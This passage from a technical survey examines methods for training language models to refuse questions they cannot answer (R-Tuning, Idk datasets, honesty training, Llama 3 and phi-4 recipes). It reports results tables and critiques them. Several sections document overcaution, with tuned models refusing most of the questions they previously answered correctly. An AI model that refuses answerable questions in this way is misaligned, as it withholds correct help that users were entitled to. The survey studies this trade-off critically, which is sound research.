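In a separate multi-task experiment, they trained on a mix of ParaRel, MMLU and three datasets that supply a text to read. In WiCE and FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in HotpotQA it answers questions that require combining several documents. They kept HaluEval, which also pairs questions with a passage, out of training. Each cell below gives the AP after R-Tuning, then the AP after plain tuning.

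| Training | Test questions | OpenLLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | ParaRel, same domains | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel | ParaRel, new domains | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU | MMLU, same domains | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU | MMLU, new domains | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |
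| Mixed | ParaRel | 69.79 / 69.62 | 77.45 / 77.91 | 77.69 / 72.67 |
| Mixed | MMLU | 24.38 / 24.39 | 54.19 / 63.88 | 73.81 / 74.95 |
| Mixed | WiCE | 56.74 / 61.05 | 55.02 / 65.47 | 71.12 / 67.17 |
| Mixed | HotpotQA | 46.54 / 36.90 | 57.57 / 41.92 | 57.99 / 44.76 |
| Mixed | FEVER | 94.22 / 85.38 | 93.30 / 88.24 | 95.23 / 94.99 |
| Mixed | HaluEval (new) | 73.85 / 72.11 | 77.17 / 76.22 | 80.36 / 75.73 |

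R-Tuning scores higher than plain tuning in 10 of the 12 single-task comparisons, but by less than one point in six of those ten. Plain tuning scores higher for LLaMA 7B on new ParaRel domains, 78.08 against 74.61. All three gaps above ten points are for LLaMA 13B, and in two of them the plain-tuned 13B model scores below the plain-tuned 7B model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that plain tuning harms the confidence of larger models while R-Tuning protects it. They may be right, but they report one score per model and no spread between runs, so a plain-tuned run that scored low by chance would look much the same.

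In ParaRel's familiar domains, plain-tuned LLaMA 7B answered 63.7% of questions correctly, yet its AP was 93.3. The probabilities it gave to its answers already separated most of the right ones from the wrong ones, although none of its training examples mentioned certainty. R-Tuning raised AP by 0.3 points, so on familiar questions it mainly taught the model to express in words a confidence that the plain-tuned model already had.

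In the multi-task experiment, plain tuning scores higher than R-Tuning in six of the 18 comparisons, in one case by only 0.01 points. R-Tuning's largest losses are about ten points each, for LLaMA 7B on MMLU and WiCE. Averaged over the six datasets, R-Tuning leads by just under 3 points for the 3B model, 0.2 for the 7B and 4.3 for the 13B. Its largest and most consistent gains are on HotpotQA, where the answer is in the supplied text, so they don't show that a model has become better at recognising gaps in its own memory.

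### Calibration

A model can rank its answers well and still be far too confident in all of them. Expected calibration error measures that. It groups the $n$ answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, that bin is off by 0.15. If it gives another 40 at 50% confidence and gets 20 right, that bin has no error. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the overall error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

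Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with a plain-tuned model that answered each question ten times, took the most common answer and used that answer's share of the ten as its confidence. R-Tuning-U had lower calibration error in all 12 comparisons. For LLaMA 7B, the error was 0.057 against 0.250 on familiar ParaRel domains and 0.132 against 0.271 on new ones. Most of R-Tuning-U's remaining error on the new domains was overconfidence, as its average confidence was 56% and its accuracy was 43%.

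R-Tuning-U also beat the voting model on average precision (AP) in every comparison, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning uncertainty in training works better than measuring it at test time. It certainly takes less computation, since it doesn't need ten answers per question. But voting is a fairly weak baseline. On familiar ParaRel domains with LLaMA 7B, voting has an AP of 87.9, compared with 93.3 for the plain-tuned model's answer probabilities and 94.4 for R-Tuning-U. On the new domains, the plain-tuned model's answer probabilities (78.1) beat R-Tuning-U (76.4).

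A further test used R-Tuning-U's "sure" confidence to rank the voting model's answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites this test as a precedent for training a model to decide which of another model's answers to release. The results were poor. For LLaMA 7B on familiar ParaRel domains, the AP was 73.1, compared with about 63 for a random order. The marker may reflect the model's own answer and transfer badly to another model's. It may also carry little information by itself, since R-Tuning's usual score combines it with the probability of the answer, which may provide most of the useful information. Either explanation would fit a model whose training data had "unsure" only after correct answers.

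### Questions that nobody can answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested refusal on three sets of unanswerable questions. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC, which comes from *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), contains questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo, so the answers cannot have been in the training data. The third set is the unanswerable part of SelfAware. The table gives refusal rates in percent. The prompt for the untuned and plain-tuned models included permission to refuse.

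| Test | Model | Untuned | Plain tuning | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | LLaMA 7B | 8.9 | 18.4 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| FalseQA | LLaMA 13B | 24.1 | 6.0 | 95.9 | 99.1 |
| NEC | LLaMA 7B | 2.0 | 20.6 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| NEC | LLaMA 13B | 4.8 | 2.4 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| SelfAware | LLaMA 7B | 17.0 | 34.8 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| SelfAware | LLaMA 13B | 28.0 | 12.2 | 96.6 | 99.7 |

The change is very large, but every question in these sets calls for a refusal, so they can't be used to detect over-refusal. The high scores may reflect blanket refusal. The 3B model tuned with replacement on MMLU refused 97.6% of the MMLU questions from new domains, all of which have answers, and the 3B replacement model in this test tied for the highest NEC score, at 99.9%.

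All three sets have answerable counterparts, which Zhang and colleagues did not use. Becker and colleagues used the ones for NEC, which is part of UnknownBench. Their strongest method raised Qwen 3 4B's refusals of unanswerable NEC questions from 43.9% to 66.3%. Judging by the precision they report, refusals of answerable NEC questions also rose, from about 12% to about 27%, so much of the apparent progress was a general increase in refusing.

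### Right answers lost

For R-Tuning-R, Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix how many questions the model answers. On new MMLU domains, LLaMA 7B answered 12.96% of the questions and got 55.56% of those right, or about 7 right answers per 100 questions asked. The plain-tuned model answered all the questions and got 38.56% of them right.

The same table allows an estimate of over-refusal, because it gives the untuned model's accuracy on all questions and on those the tuned model answered. Out of every 100 new-domain MMLU questions, the untuned LLaMA 7B got 31.09 right. The tuned model answered only 12.96, and the untuned model had got 44.01% of those right, or 5.7 questions. So the tuned model refused about 82% of the questions that the untuned model had answered correctly (about 25 of 31).

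| Test questions | Model | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered | Right per 100, R-Tuning-R | Wrong per 100, R-Tuning-R | Right per 100, plain tuning | Refused, of those right before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 7B | 44.1% | 86.0% | 37.9 | 6.2 | 63.7 | 16% |
| ParaRel, same domains | 13B | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3 | 5.7 | 66.5 | 17% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 7B | 28.1% | 69.5% | 19.5 | 8.6 | 43.4 | 49% |
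| ParaRel, new domains | 13B | 30.2% | 76.1% | 23.0 | 7.2 | 41.8 | 40% |
| MMLU, same domains | 7B | 9.6% | 46.4% | 4.4 | 5.1 | 33.3 | 85% |
| MMLU, same domains | 13B | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.4 | 18.1 | 43.0 | 43% |
| MMLU, new domains | 7B | 13.0% | 55.6% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 38.6 | 82% |
| MMLU, new domains | 13B | 48.3% | 67.3% | 32.5 | 15.8 | 51.2 | 37% |

The MMLU figures for LLaMA 7B overstate the loss, since many of its right answers before tuning were guesses. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, 31.09% accuracy corresponds to knowing only about 8 answers in 100. But by the same correction, the plain-tuned model knew about 18 in 100 and R-Tuning-R correctly answered only about 5 from knowledge, so R-Tuning-R still lost most of the answers the plain-tuned model knew.

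ParaRel is the clearer test because lucky guesses are rarer there. On new domains, LLaMA 7B gave 24 fewer right answers and 48 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions after R-Tuning than after plain tuning. This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. In Gekhman and colleagues' trial, where the test questions were like the training questions, the threshold was about a fifth.

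Zhang and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost answers by training in two stages. They first trained on half the data with replacement targets, then trained on either the reference answer or "unknown" for each question, whichever had the smaller loss. On new ParaRel domains, LLaMA 7B now answered 49% of the questions. Right answers rose from 19.5 to 27.3 per 100 questions, but wrong answers rose from 8.6 to 21.9. The researchers concluded that no training method could give both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because the model's knowledge is limited.

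A stricter label seems to improve the trade-off between correct answers lost and wrong answers avoided, at least compared with plain tuning. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per training question and used "I don't know" as the label only if all of them were wrong. Averaged over four benchmarks without retrieved text, Llama 3.1 8B then gave 19.9 right and 33.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 24.8 and 75.2 after plain tuning. But the untuned model, with a suitable prompt, had given 32.1 right and 53.1 wrong. A good part of the improvement over plain tuning is therefore due to plain tuning having made the model worse.

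### Is refusal a general skill?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill", meaning that it doesn't depend on the task and improves with training on more tasks. Some of their evidence supports a modest form of this claim. The untuned LLaMA 7B got 34% of the new-domain ParaRel questions right, but 63% of those that the tuned model, R-Tuning-R, chose to answer. Both figures are for the untuned model's answers, so the difference must come from the choice of questions. The tuned model chose well in domains it had not trained on. For LLaMA 13B on new MMLU domains, the corresponding figures are 48% and 63%.

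The tendency to answer questions the model had previously got right carried over less well to new domains. LLaMA 7B refused 16% of these questions in familiar ParaRel domains and 49% in new ones. On MMLU, the 7B model already refused so many of them in familiar domains that the rate was no higher in new ones, and the 13B model refused slightly fewer in new domains than in familiar ones.

The new domains are also an easy test, because their questions come from the same dataset and have the same format as the training questions. HaluEval is the only unseen dataset in the average-precision comparison, and R-Tuning leads by 1 to 5 points on it. The claim about training on more tasks is also only partly supported. LLaMA 7B scored 54.2 on MMLU after mixed training, below both its scores after training on MMLU alone (59.1 and 68.7), though the test questions may not have been identical.

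An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used test datasets that differed more from the training data. They trained two newer models on ParaRel with R-Tuning, counted "unsure" as a refusal, and tested the models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and SciQ (science exam questions). The figures are correct answers per 100 questions.

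| Test | Llama 3 8B, untuned | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 44.1 | 31.8 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 51.7 | 15.1 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 27.6 | 4.5 |
| SciQ | 65.3 | 14.6 | 68.8 | 19.9 |

On TriviaQA, Llama 3 lost 42 right answers per 100 questions, and it had made only about 32 mistakes per 100 before tuning. Even if R-Tuning had prevented all of those mistakes, it would have removed more right answers than wrong ones. An and Xu did not include a plain-tuned model, so some of the fall could come simply from training on ParaRel. They did include untuned models prompted to answer "sure" or "unsure". On a score that combines answering and refusing, the prompted Qwen beat the R-Tuned one on all three new datasets, though narrowly on two. The prompted Llama scored higher than the R-Tuned one on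 TriviaQA but clearly lower on the other two.

Tjandra and colleagues found a similar weakness even without a change of dataset. They tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions at a time and scored it with a distance that penalises both wrong and missing answers. For $I$ wrong and $C$ right answers to $N$ questions, it is

$$\text{AED}=\sqrt{\frac{I^2+(N-C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

A score of zero means that every answer was right, and one means that every answer was wrong. The score favours answering, because refusing everything scores 0.71 and a model that never refuses does better than that once it gets 30% right. With short answers to new datasets, R-Tuning scored 0.508, better than the untuned model's 0.525. It did slightly worse than the untuned model with short answers to familiar datasets and with full-sentence answers to either. R-Tuning-U did better than the untuned model on short answers but far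 worse on full sentences, scoring 0.521 against the untuned model's 0.380 on familiar datasets. This is to be expected, because R-Tuning-U counts rewordings as disagreement. Tjandra and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited all their tuned models.

Transfer can also fail within factual recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on real associations with the subject of the question from those that don't. A LLaMA model tuned to refuse questions that led to wrong answers without such associations refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where its wrong answers drew on real associations.

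## Idk datasets and honesty training: measuring knowledge by repeated sampling

A model that gets a question right six times in ten will pass R-Tuning's one-attempt test 60% of the time, so chance partly decides which label the question gets. Two studies reduced this noise by having the model answer each training question ten times. One study counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, while the other required at least one right answer.

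### Ten attempts and a threshold

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, started from Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. The model answered each TriviaQA question ten times, with some randomness. A reply counted as right if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. A question counted as known if the share of right replies reached a cut-off called the Ik ("I know") threshold. The main experiments set this threshold at 1.0, so all ten replies had to be right.

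The labelled questions and their training targets make up an Idk ("I don't know") dataset. The target for every unknown question is the same refusal, ending "I am not sure what the answer is", while the target for each known question is one of the model's own correct replies. Unlike R-Tuning's padding version, this training never requires the model to memorise a fact it lacks. There are 78,899 training questions and 11,313 test questions, and at a threshold of 1.0, 45% of the test questions count as known.

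Suppose a model is asked ten times which country the Sky Train Rail bridge is in. It answers Canada, which is correct, six times and Thailand four times, so its share of correct replies is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the question counts as known and the target is one of the six correct replies. With a threshold of 1.0, the question counts as unknown and the target is the refusal.

Which label is better again depends on the penalty $w$ for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a refusal scores zero, a question that the model gets right with probability $p$ is worth answering when

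$$p-(1-p)\,w>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

For the bridge question, answering is better than declining as long as $w$ is below 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 is appropriate when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and a threshold of 0.9 when the penalty is nine times the reward. No finite penalty justifies a threshold of 1.0, although ten correct answers in ten attempts still leave some doubt about the true probability.

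Ten attempts also leave some noise in the labels, especially at the extremes. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten right answers in a row ($0.9^{10}$), so the strict threshold would usually mark that question as unknown. Grading one right answer as wrong has the same effect. At a threshold of 0.1, questions the model doesn't know can be marked as known, since a model with a 5% chance of guessing right will do so at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time.

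### Why a stricter threshold produces more refusals

Raising the threshold replaces some right answers in the training data with refusals, while the questions and the model's knowledge stay the same. Cheng and colleagues trained on datasets with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that the tuned model gave fewer right answers and more refusals as the threshold rose.

The effect can be larger than the change in the labels. For a new question, the model has to go by how often similar training questions had a refusal as their target. If 55 of 100 similar questions did, a model that always picks the most likely reply may refuse all 100, including the 45 labelled as known. Refusals also all use the same wording while answers vary, which makes the model more likely to pick a refusal. This would fit the result at a threshold of 1.0, where 55% of the test questions were unknown but the tuned model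 refused 65%.

Cheng and colleagues measured success with a "truthful rate", the share of test questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly refused. This rate kept rising with the threshold, and they concluded that a strict threshold helps the model tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Part of that rise comes from the scoring. A right answer counts whatever the question's label, but a refusal counts only if the question is labelled unknown. Refusing the bridge question, for example, is an over-refusal at a threshold of 0.5 and a success at 1.0. Stricter test labels can therefore raise the truthful rate of a fixed set of replies but never lower it.

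### Six ways to use the same labels

Cheng and colleagues compared six methods. The simplest was a prompt that told the untuned model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Supervised tuning trained the model directly on the Idk dataset.

Three further methods used preference data, which pair a better reply with a worse one. The researchers tuned a model on half of the Idk dataset and sampled its replies to the other half. For known questions, they marked a right reply as better than the refusal, and for unknown questions, they marked the refusal as better than a wrong reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs. The other two methods first use the pairs to train a reward model that scores replies. Best-of-n sampling then draws ten replies and keeps the one with the highest score, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the language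 model so that its replies score higher.

The sixth method, hindsight instruction relabelling, combines the datasets for all ten thresholds. Each question begins with a confidence level, calculated as 1.1 minus the threshold, so the bridge question appears with an answer at some levels and a refusal at others. A user can make the model more or less cautious by changing the number in the prompt, without retraining.

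The table gives results per 100 questions at a threshold of 1.0. Each cell lists right answers, refusals of unknown questions, and their sum, in that order. The table also includes a policy of refusing everything, for comparison.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 + 29.6 = 66.9 | 19.8 + 41.7 = 61.5 |
| Supervised tuning | 28.6 + 46.2 = 74.8 | 15.9 + 54.0 = 69.9 |
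| DPO | 39.3 + 38.6 = 77.9 | 20.9 + 45.6 = 66.5 |
| Best-of-n | 38.4 + 40.6 = 79.0 | 20.6 + 47.4 = 68.0 |
| PPO | 35.9 + 40.6 = 76.5 | 23.1 + 42.1 = 65.2 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 27.4 + 48.6 = 75.9 | 15.4 + 56.9 = 72.3 |
| Refusing everything | 0 + 55.0 = 55.0 | 0 + 75.4 = 75.4 |

The remainder in each cell consists of wrong answers and over-refusals. For supervised tuning on TriviaQA, wrong answers accounted for 6.0 and over-refusals for 19.2. The tuned model refused 43% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly all ten times.

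DPO and best-of-n gave more correct answers than the prompt on both datasets, and refused more unknown questions. Supervised tuning gave fewer correct answers than the prompt on both. Best-of-n had the highest total on TriviaQA, but it needs ten replies per question.

On Natural Questions, all the trained methods had higher truthful rates than the prompt alone. But the model knew the answers to only 24.7% of the questions, so refusing every question would have scored higher still. The high truthful rates are therefore weak evidence that the models chose well which questions to refuse. A third test set, with questions about invented entities, was easy even without training. With the prompt alone, the model refused 91.7% of them, compared with 98.0% after supervised tuning.

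### How preference training recovered answers

On TriviaQA, DPO gave 10.7 more right answers per 100 questions than supervised tuning and 7.6 fewer correct refusals. Cheng and colleagues report that over-refusals fell, and they attribute the change to preference training encouraging the model to answer. The DPO loss shows how it can do so:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

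Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the better reply and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ was 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right answer to a known question and halves that of the refusal, the loss falls to 0.63.

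Supervised tuning on a known question raises the probability of one right reply and lowers the refusal's probability only as a side effect. DPO treats the refusal as the losing reply and lowers its probability directly. The way the researchers built the pairs may have pushed the model further towards answering. After supervised tuning, the model refused 84% of unknown questions, so it probably produced few wrong replies to pair with refusals. It answered more than half of the known questions, which would have supplied many pairs that favour answering. The reward model learned from pairs built in the same way, so a similar imbalance could explain why best-of-n and PPO also moved towards answering.

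The same tendency was less useful on Natural Questions, where the model had less knowledge. Compared with supervised tuning, DPO produced 5.0 more right answers per 100 questions there but 8.4 fewer correct refusals.

DPO was also sensitive to its settings. With the preference loss alone, the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence properly, and its truthful rate was 66.1%. Adding the ordinary supervised loss with a weight of 0.01 raised it to 77.9%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which identified refusals by their fixed wording and would have missed reworded ones. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the added loss lowered the truthful rate from 74.3% to 72.4%.

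### Labels from another model

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the labels have to come from the model being trained. They tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Idk datasets built from the answers of two other chat models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. They also tuned larger Llama models, each on labels built from its own answers. The figures are for supervised tuning, per 100 TriviaQA questions.

| Model and source of labels | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unknown refused | Over-refusals |
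|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, own labels | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Mistral's labels | 18.4 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Baichuan's labels | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, own labels | 33.9 | 7.2 | 41.4 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, own labels | 57.8 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 10.8 |

With Baichuan's labels, the 7B model refused 81% of the questions it knew the answers to. The other models' datasets contained more refusals, which alone would make a tuned model more cautious. Extra caution should also make the remaining answers more reliable, but accuracy on answered questions rose only from 83% with the model's own labels to 84% with Baichuan's, while the answer rate fell from 35% to 11%. The additional refusals were therefore close to random with respect to what the model knew. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that refusals have to match the gaps in the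 particular model's own knowledge.

The 70B model had a higher truthful rate than the 7B model, about 80% compared with 75%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at telling known from unknown questions. The comparison is loose, because each model has its own labels and the larger one can answer more questions correctly.

### The honesty scores

Yang and colleagues set their threshold at the opposite end. In *Alignment for Honesty*, a question is known if the model gets it right at least once in ten attempts. Their scores compare each reply with the same model's reply before honesty training. Let $C$, $W$ and $R$ stand for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and let $N_{W\to R}$ be the number of questions that the model got wrong before training and refused afterwards. Then

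$$\text{Prudence}=\frac{N_{W\to R}+N_{R\to R}}{N_{W\to R}+N_{R\to R}+N_{W\to W}+N_{R\to W}}$$

$$\text{Over-conservativeness}=\frac{N_{C\to R}}{N_{C\to C}+N_{C\to W}+N_{C\to R}}$$

Suppose that before training, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. After training, it answers 60 of the 70 correctly, gets 3 wrong and refuses 7. Of the other 30, it refuses 15, gets 12 wrong and answers 3 correctly. Over-conservativeness is 7/70, or 10%. Prudence is 15/27, or 56%, because the formula leaves out the 3 of these 30 questions that the model now gets right. The honesty score, the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, is 73%.

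In these scores, whether a question counts as known depends on one earlier answer, even though the training labels use ten. A lucky guess therefore counts as knowledge, and refusing to answer that question later lowers the score.

### Refusing outright or stating a confidence

Yang and colleagues tried several kinds of training target, mainly with Llama 2 13B Chat. They used 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had answered correctly in a single attempt without randomness. The table shows what each version would do with the bridge question, which the model answered correctly in six of its ten attempts.

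| Version | Training target |
|---|---|
| Absolute | One of the model's right answers |
| Confidence-Num | A statement that the model is about 60% confident, then a right answer |
| Confidence-Verb | A phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that", then a right answer |
| Multisample | Ten separate examples, six with right answers and four with refusals |

In the first three versions, the target is a plain refusal if none of the ten attempts is right. Multisample has no threshold. It trains the model on both answers and refusals to the same question, and the loss is lowest when the model refuses the bridge question with probability 0.4.

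The baseline was plain instruction tuning, with the same targets as Absolute except that questions labelled unknown, about a quarter of the data, kept their reference answers. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the targets for unknown questions. The results on TriviaQA, in percent, were as follows.

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
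| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Plain tuning | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Absolute refused nearly half of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and its accuracy was almost the same as after plain tuning. Confidence-Verb, which states a confidence, refused more unknown questions than Absolute and had higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues credit the finer signal, which distinguishes questions the model nearly always gets right from those it rarely does. They did not test whether the stated confidence was accurate, so a "90%" from this model need not mean a 90% chance of being right.

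The accuracy figures are slightly high because they include right answers given alongside a refusal phrase. Multisample's lead in honesty may partly reflect its larger training set. Its dataset was ten times as large as the others, so it processed five times as many examples even though it trained for one epoch instead of two.

The two thresholds can be roughly compared on the same model, because Yang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment applying Confidence-Verb to Llama 2 7B Chat, the model in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments. Its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.1%, and the reported scores imply roughly 10 to 15 wrong answers per 100 questions. Cheng's supervised model gave 6 wrong answers per 100 but only 29 right ones. On these figures, Cheng's stricter method gave perhaps 4 to 9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 40 fewer right ones. Besides the threshold,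 the studies differed in their graders and slightly in their test sets, and Cheng's training was much longer. Even so, the loss of right answers is too large to accept in a general-purpose assistant without a strong reason.

### Results outside the training questions

Yang and colleagues tested the same 13B models on three other question sets. The first has 5,325 unambiguous questions from Natural Questions. The second asks who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers from 2023, and the model should not know the answers. The third has 1,000 easy questions that the untuned model wrote and answered correctly.

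| Training | Natural Questions: prudence | Natural Questions: over-conservativeness | Natural Questions: accuracy | 2023 papers: prudence | Easy questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 49.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Plain tuning | 0.2 | 0 | 45.2 | 0 | 87.7 |
| Prompt only | 19.8 | 5.0 | 46.9 | 28.9 | 96.8 |
| Absolute | 31.0 | 9.8 | 47.5 | 34.2 | 95.9 |
| Confidence-Num | 47.3 | 12.2 | 47.0 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
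| Confidence-Verb | 51.1 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 79.9 | 96.8 |
| Multisample | 64.7 | 24.4 | 44.3 | 86.2 | 96.2 |

The easy questions give the clearest evidence against plain tuning. After plain tuning, the model failed 12.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and it never refused to answer. After training with Absolute, which used the same questions and the same targets for the known ones, it failed only 4.1%. Training on answers the model didn't know had evidently damaged its use of facts it did know, as Gekhman and colleagues also found.

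Confidence-Verb carried over well to Natural Questions. Its prudence was slightly lower than on TriviaQA, and it lost almost no accuracy. Multisample kept its prudence but became more cautious about questions it could answer, and its over-conservativeness rose from 15.9% to 24.4%.

The results on the 2023 papers are harder to interpret because all 1,000 questions have the same form and there is no matching set about older, well-known papers. A model that had learned to say it doesn't know whenever it is asked who wrote a paper would score just as well as one that could recognise which papers it had never seen.

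The learned refusals hardly carried over to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, Confidence-Verb's prudence was 2.6% and Multisample's was 9.5%. Adding just 284 MMLU examples to the training data raised Multisample's prudence to 79.0%, but over-conservativeness rose to 44.6% and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. The refusals may have carried over poorly partly because a model can always guess on a multiple-choice question, but the experiment also suggests that question format strongly influences whether a tuned model refuses.

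Refusal did not spread noticeably to other kinds of request. On 1,320 tasks such as summarising, writing and coding, GPT-4 rated the untuned model's replies 8.62 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.61 for Confidence-Verb and 8.56 for Multisample. Ratings for code fell from 6.11 to about 5.7. All the factual tests relied on the model's memory. Li and colleagues later retested honesty training on contextual questions.

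Repeated sampling measures only how often a model's answers agree with the answer key. One TriviaQA question asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, and its reference answer is "True". The untuned model repeatedly replied that he wasn't, or that there was no evidence for it, and Yang and colleagues consider the reference answer doubtful. A question like this would count as unknown even if the model's answer were better than the key.

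### Repeated sampling in released models

Meta used the same approach in its publicly released Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a "knowledge probing" step in post-training. Meta took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, then answer it several times without the passage. Llama 3 then compared each answer with the passage and judged whether it was informative, meaning that it made a claim. If the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal as a training target.

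This rule is closer to Yang's threshold than to Cheng's. The bridge question would not get a refusal, since six of its ten answers were right. The rule also focuses on the most harmful cases, where the model gives a definite answer every time and is always wrong. Because the questions come from pre-training text, the probe finds facts that were in the training data but that the model failed to retain. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's high refusal rate in HalluLens fits with training of this kind, but many other post-training steps could also have contributed.

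Microsoft's phi-4, a small model from December 2024, was trained to admit ignorance using supervised refusals and preference pairs. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), it almost never did so before this training. When asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, for instance, it would invent a plausible name. The developers ran the model several times on questions from sources such as TriviaQA. In supervised tuning, the target was the correct answer if the model was usually right and a refusal if it was usually wrong. They also used GPT-4o to make real questions unanswerable, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with an invented name in a question about crossing the Atlantic. The target for all of these questions was a refusal.

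The preference data needed no threshold. If phi-4 sometimes answered a question correctly, the developers added a pair that ranked the correct answer above a refusal. If it sometimes answered wrongly, they added a pair that ranked a refusal above the wrong answer. The bridge question would get both pairs, ranking a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. The pairs used only the first five tokens of each reply, roughly where it becomes clear whether the model is answering or refusing.

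The *Phi-4 Technical Report* defends this trade with a hypothetical model that answers 6% of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly and 94% incorrectly. If training changed that to 3% correct, 3% incorrect and 94% refused, the benchmark's F1 score would fall slightly, although most users would surely prefer the second model. Even after this training, the released phi-4 still sometimes invented a biography when asked who a person with a plausible name was.

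A similar recipe appeared in a 2025 contest that gave 1 point for a right answer and took 1 away for a wrong one, so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a system that looked up information before answering. Its developers therefore labelled a question unanswerable if the whole system got it wrong, even if the model might have remembered the answer. They then used supervised refusals and the same two kinds of preference pair as Cheng and colleagues. They also defined a reward of $k$ for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With $k=1$, this matches the contest's scoring, and a larger $k$ would make the system more willing to answer.

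## US-Tuning: recognising that the given text lacks the answer

R-Tuning and the Idk datasets deal with facts missing from a model's weights. Many applications, instead of relying on the weights, retrieve a document, put it in the prompt and ask the model to answer from it. The model then has to recognise when the document lacks the answer. Li and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published a training method for this case in June 2024. They first called it uncertainty-sensitive tuning, but had renamed it Uncertainty-and-Sensitivity-Aware Tuning, or US-Tuning, by the time it appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025.

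Contextual questions are easier to label than questions that test a model's memory, because whether a passage contains an answer doesn't depend on which model reads it. One set of labels therefore works for every model, and producing it doesn't require sampling answers. Training a model to admit gaps in its memory requires an estimate of what that particular model knows. Cheng and colleagues found that labels built from another model's answers led to many needless refusals.

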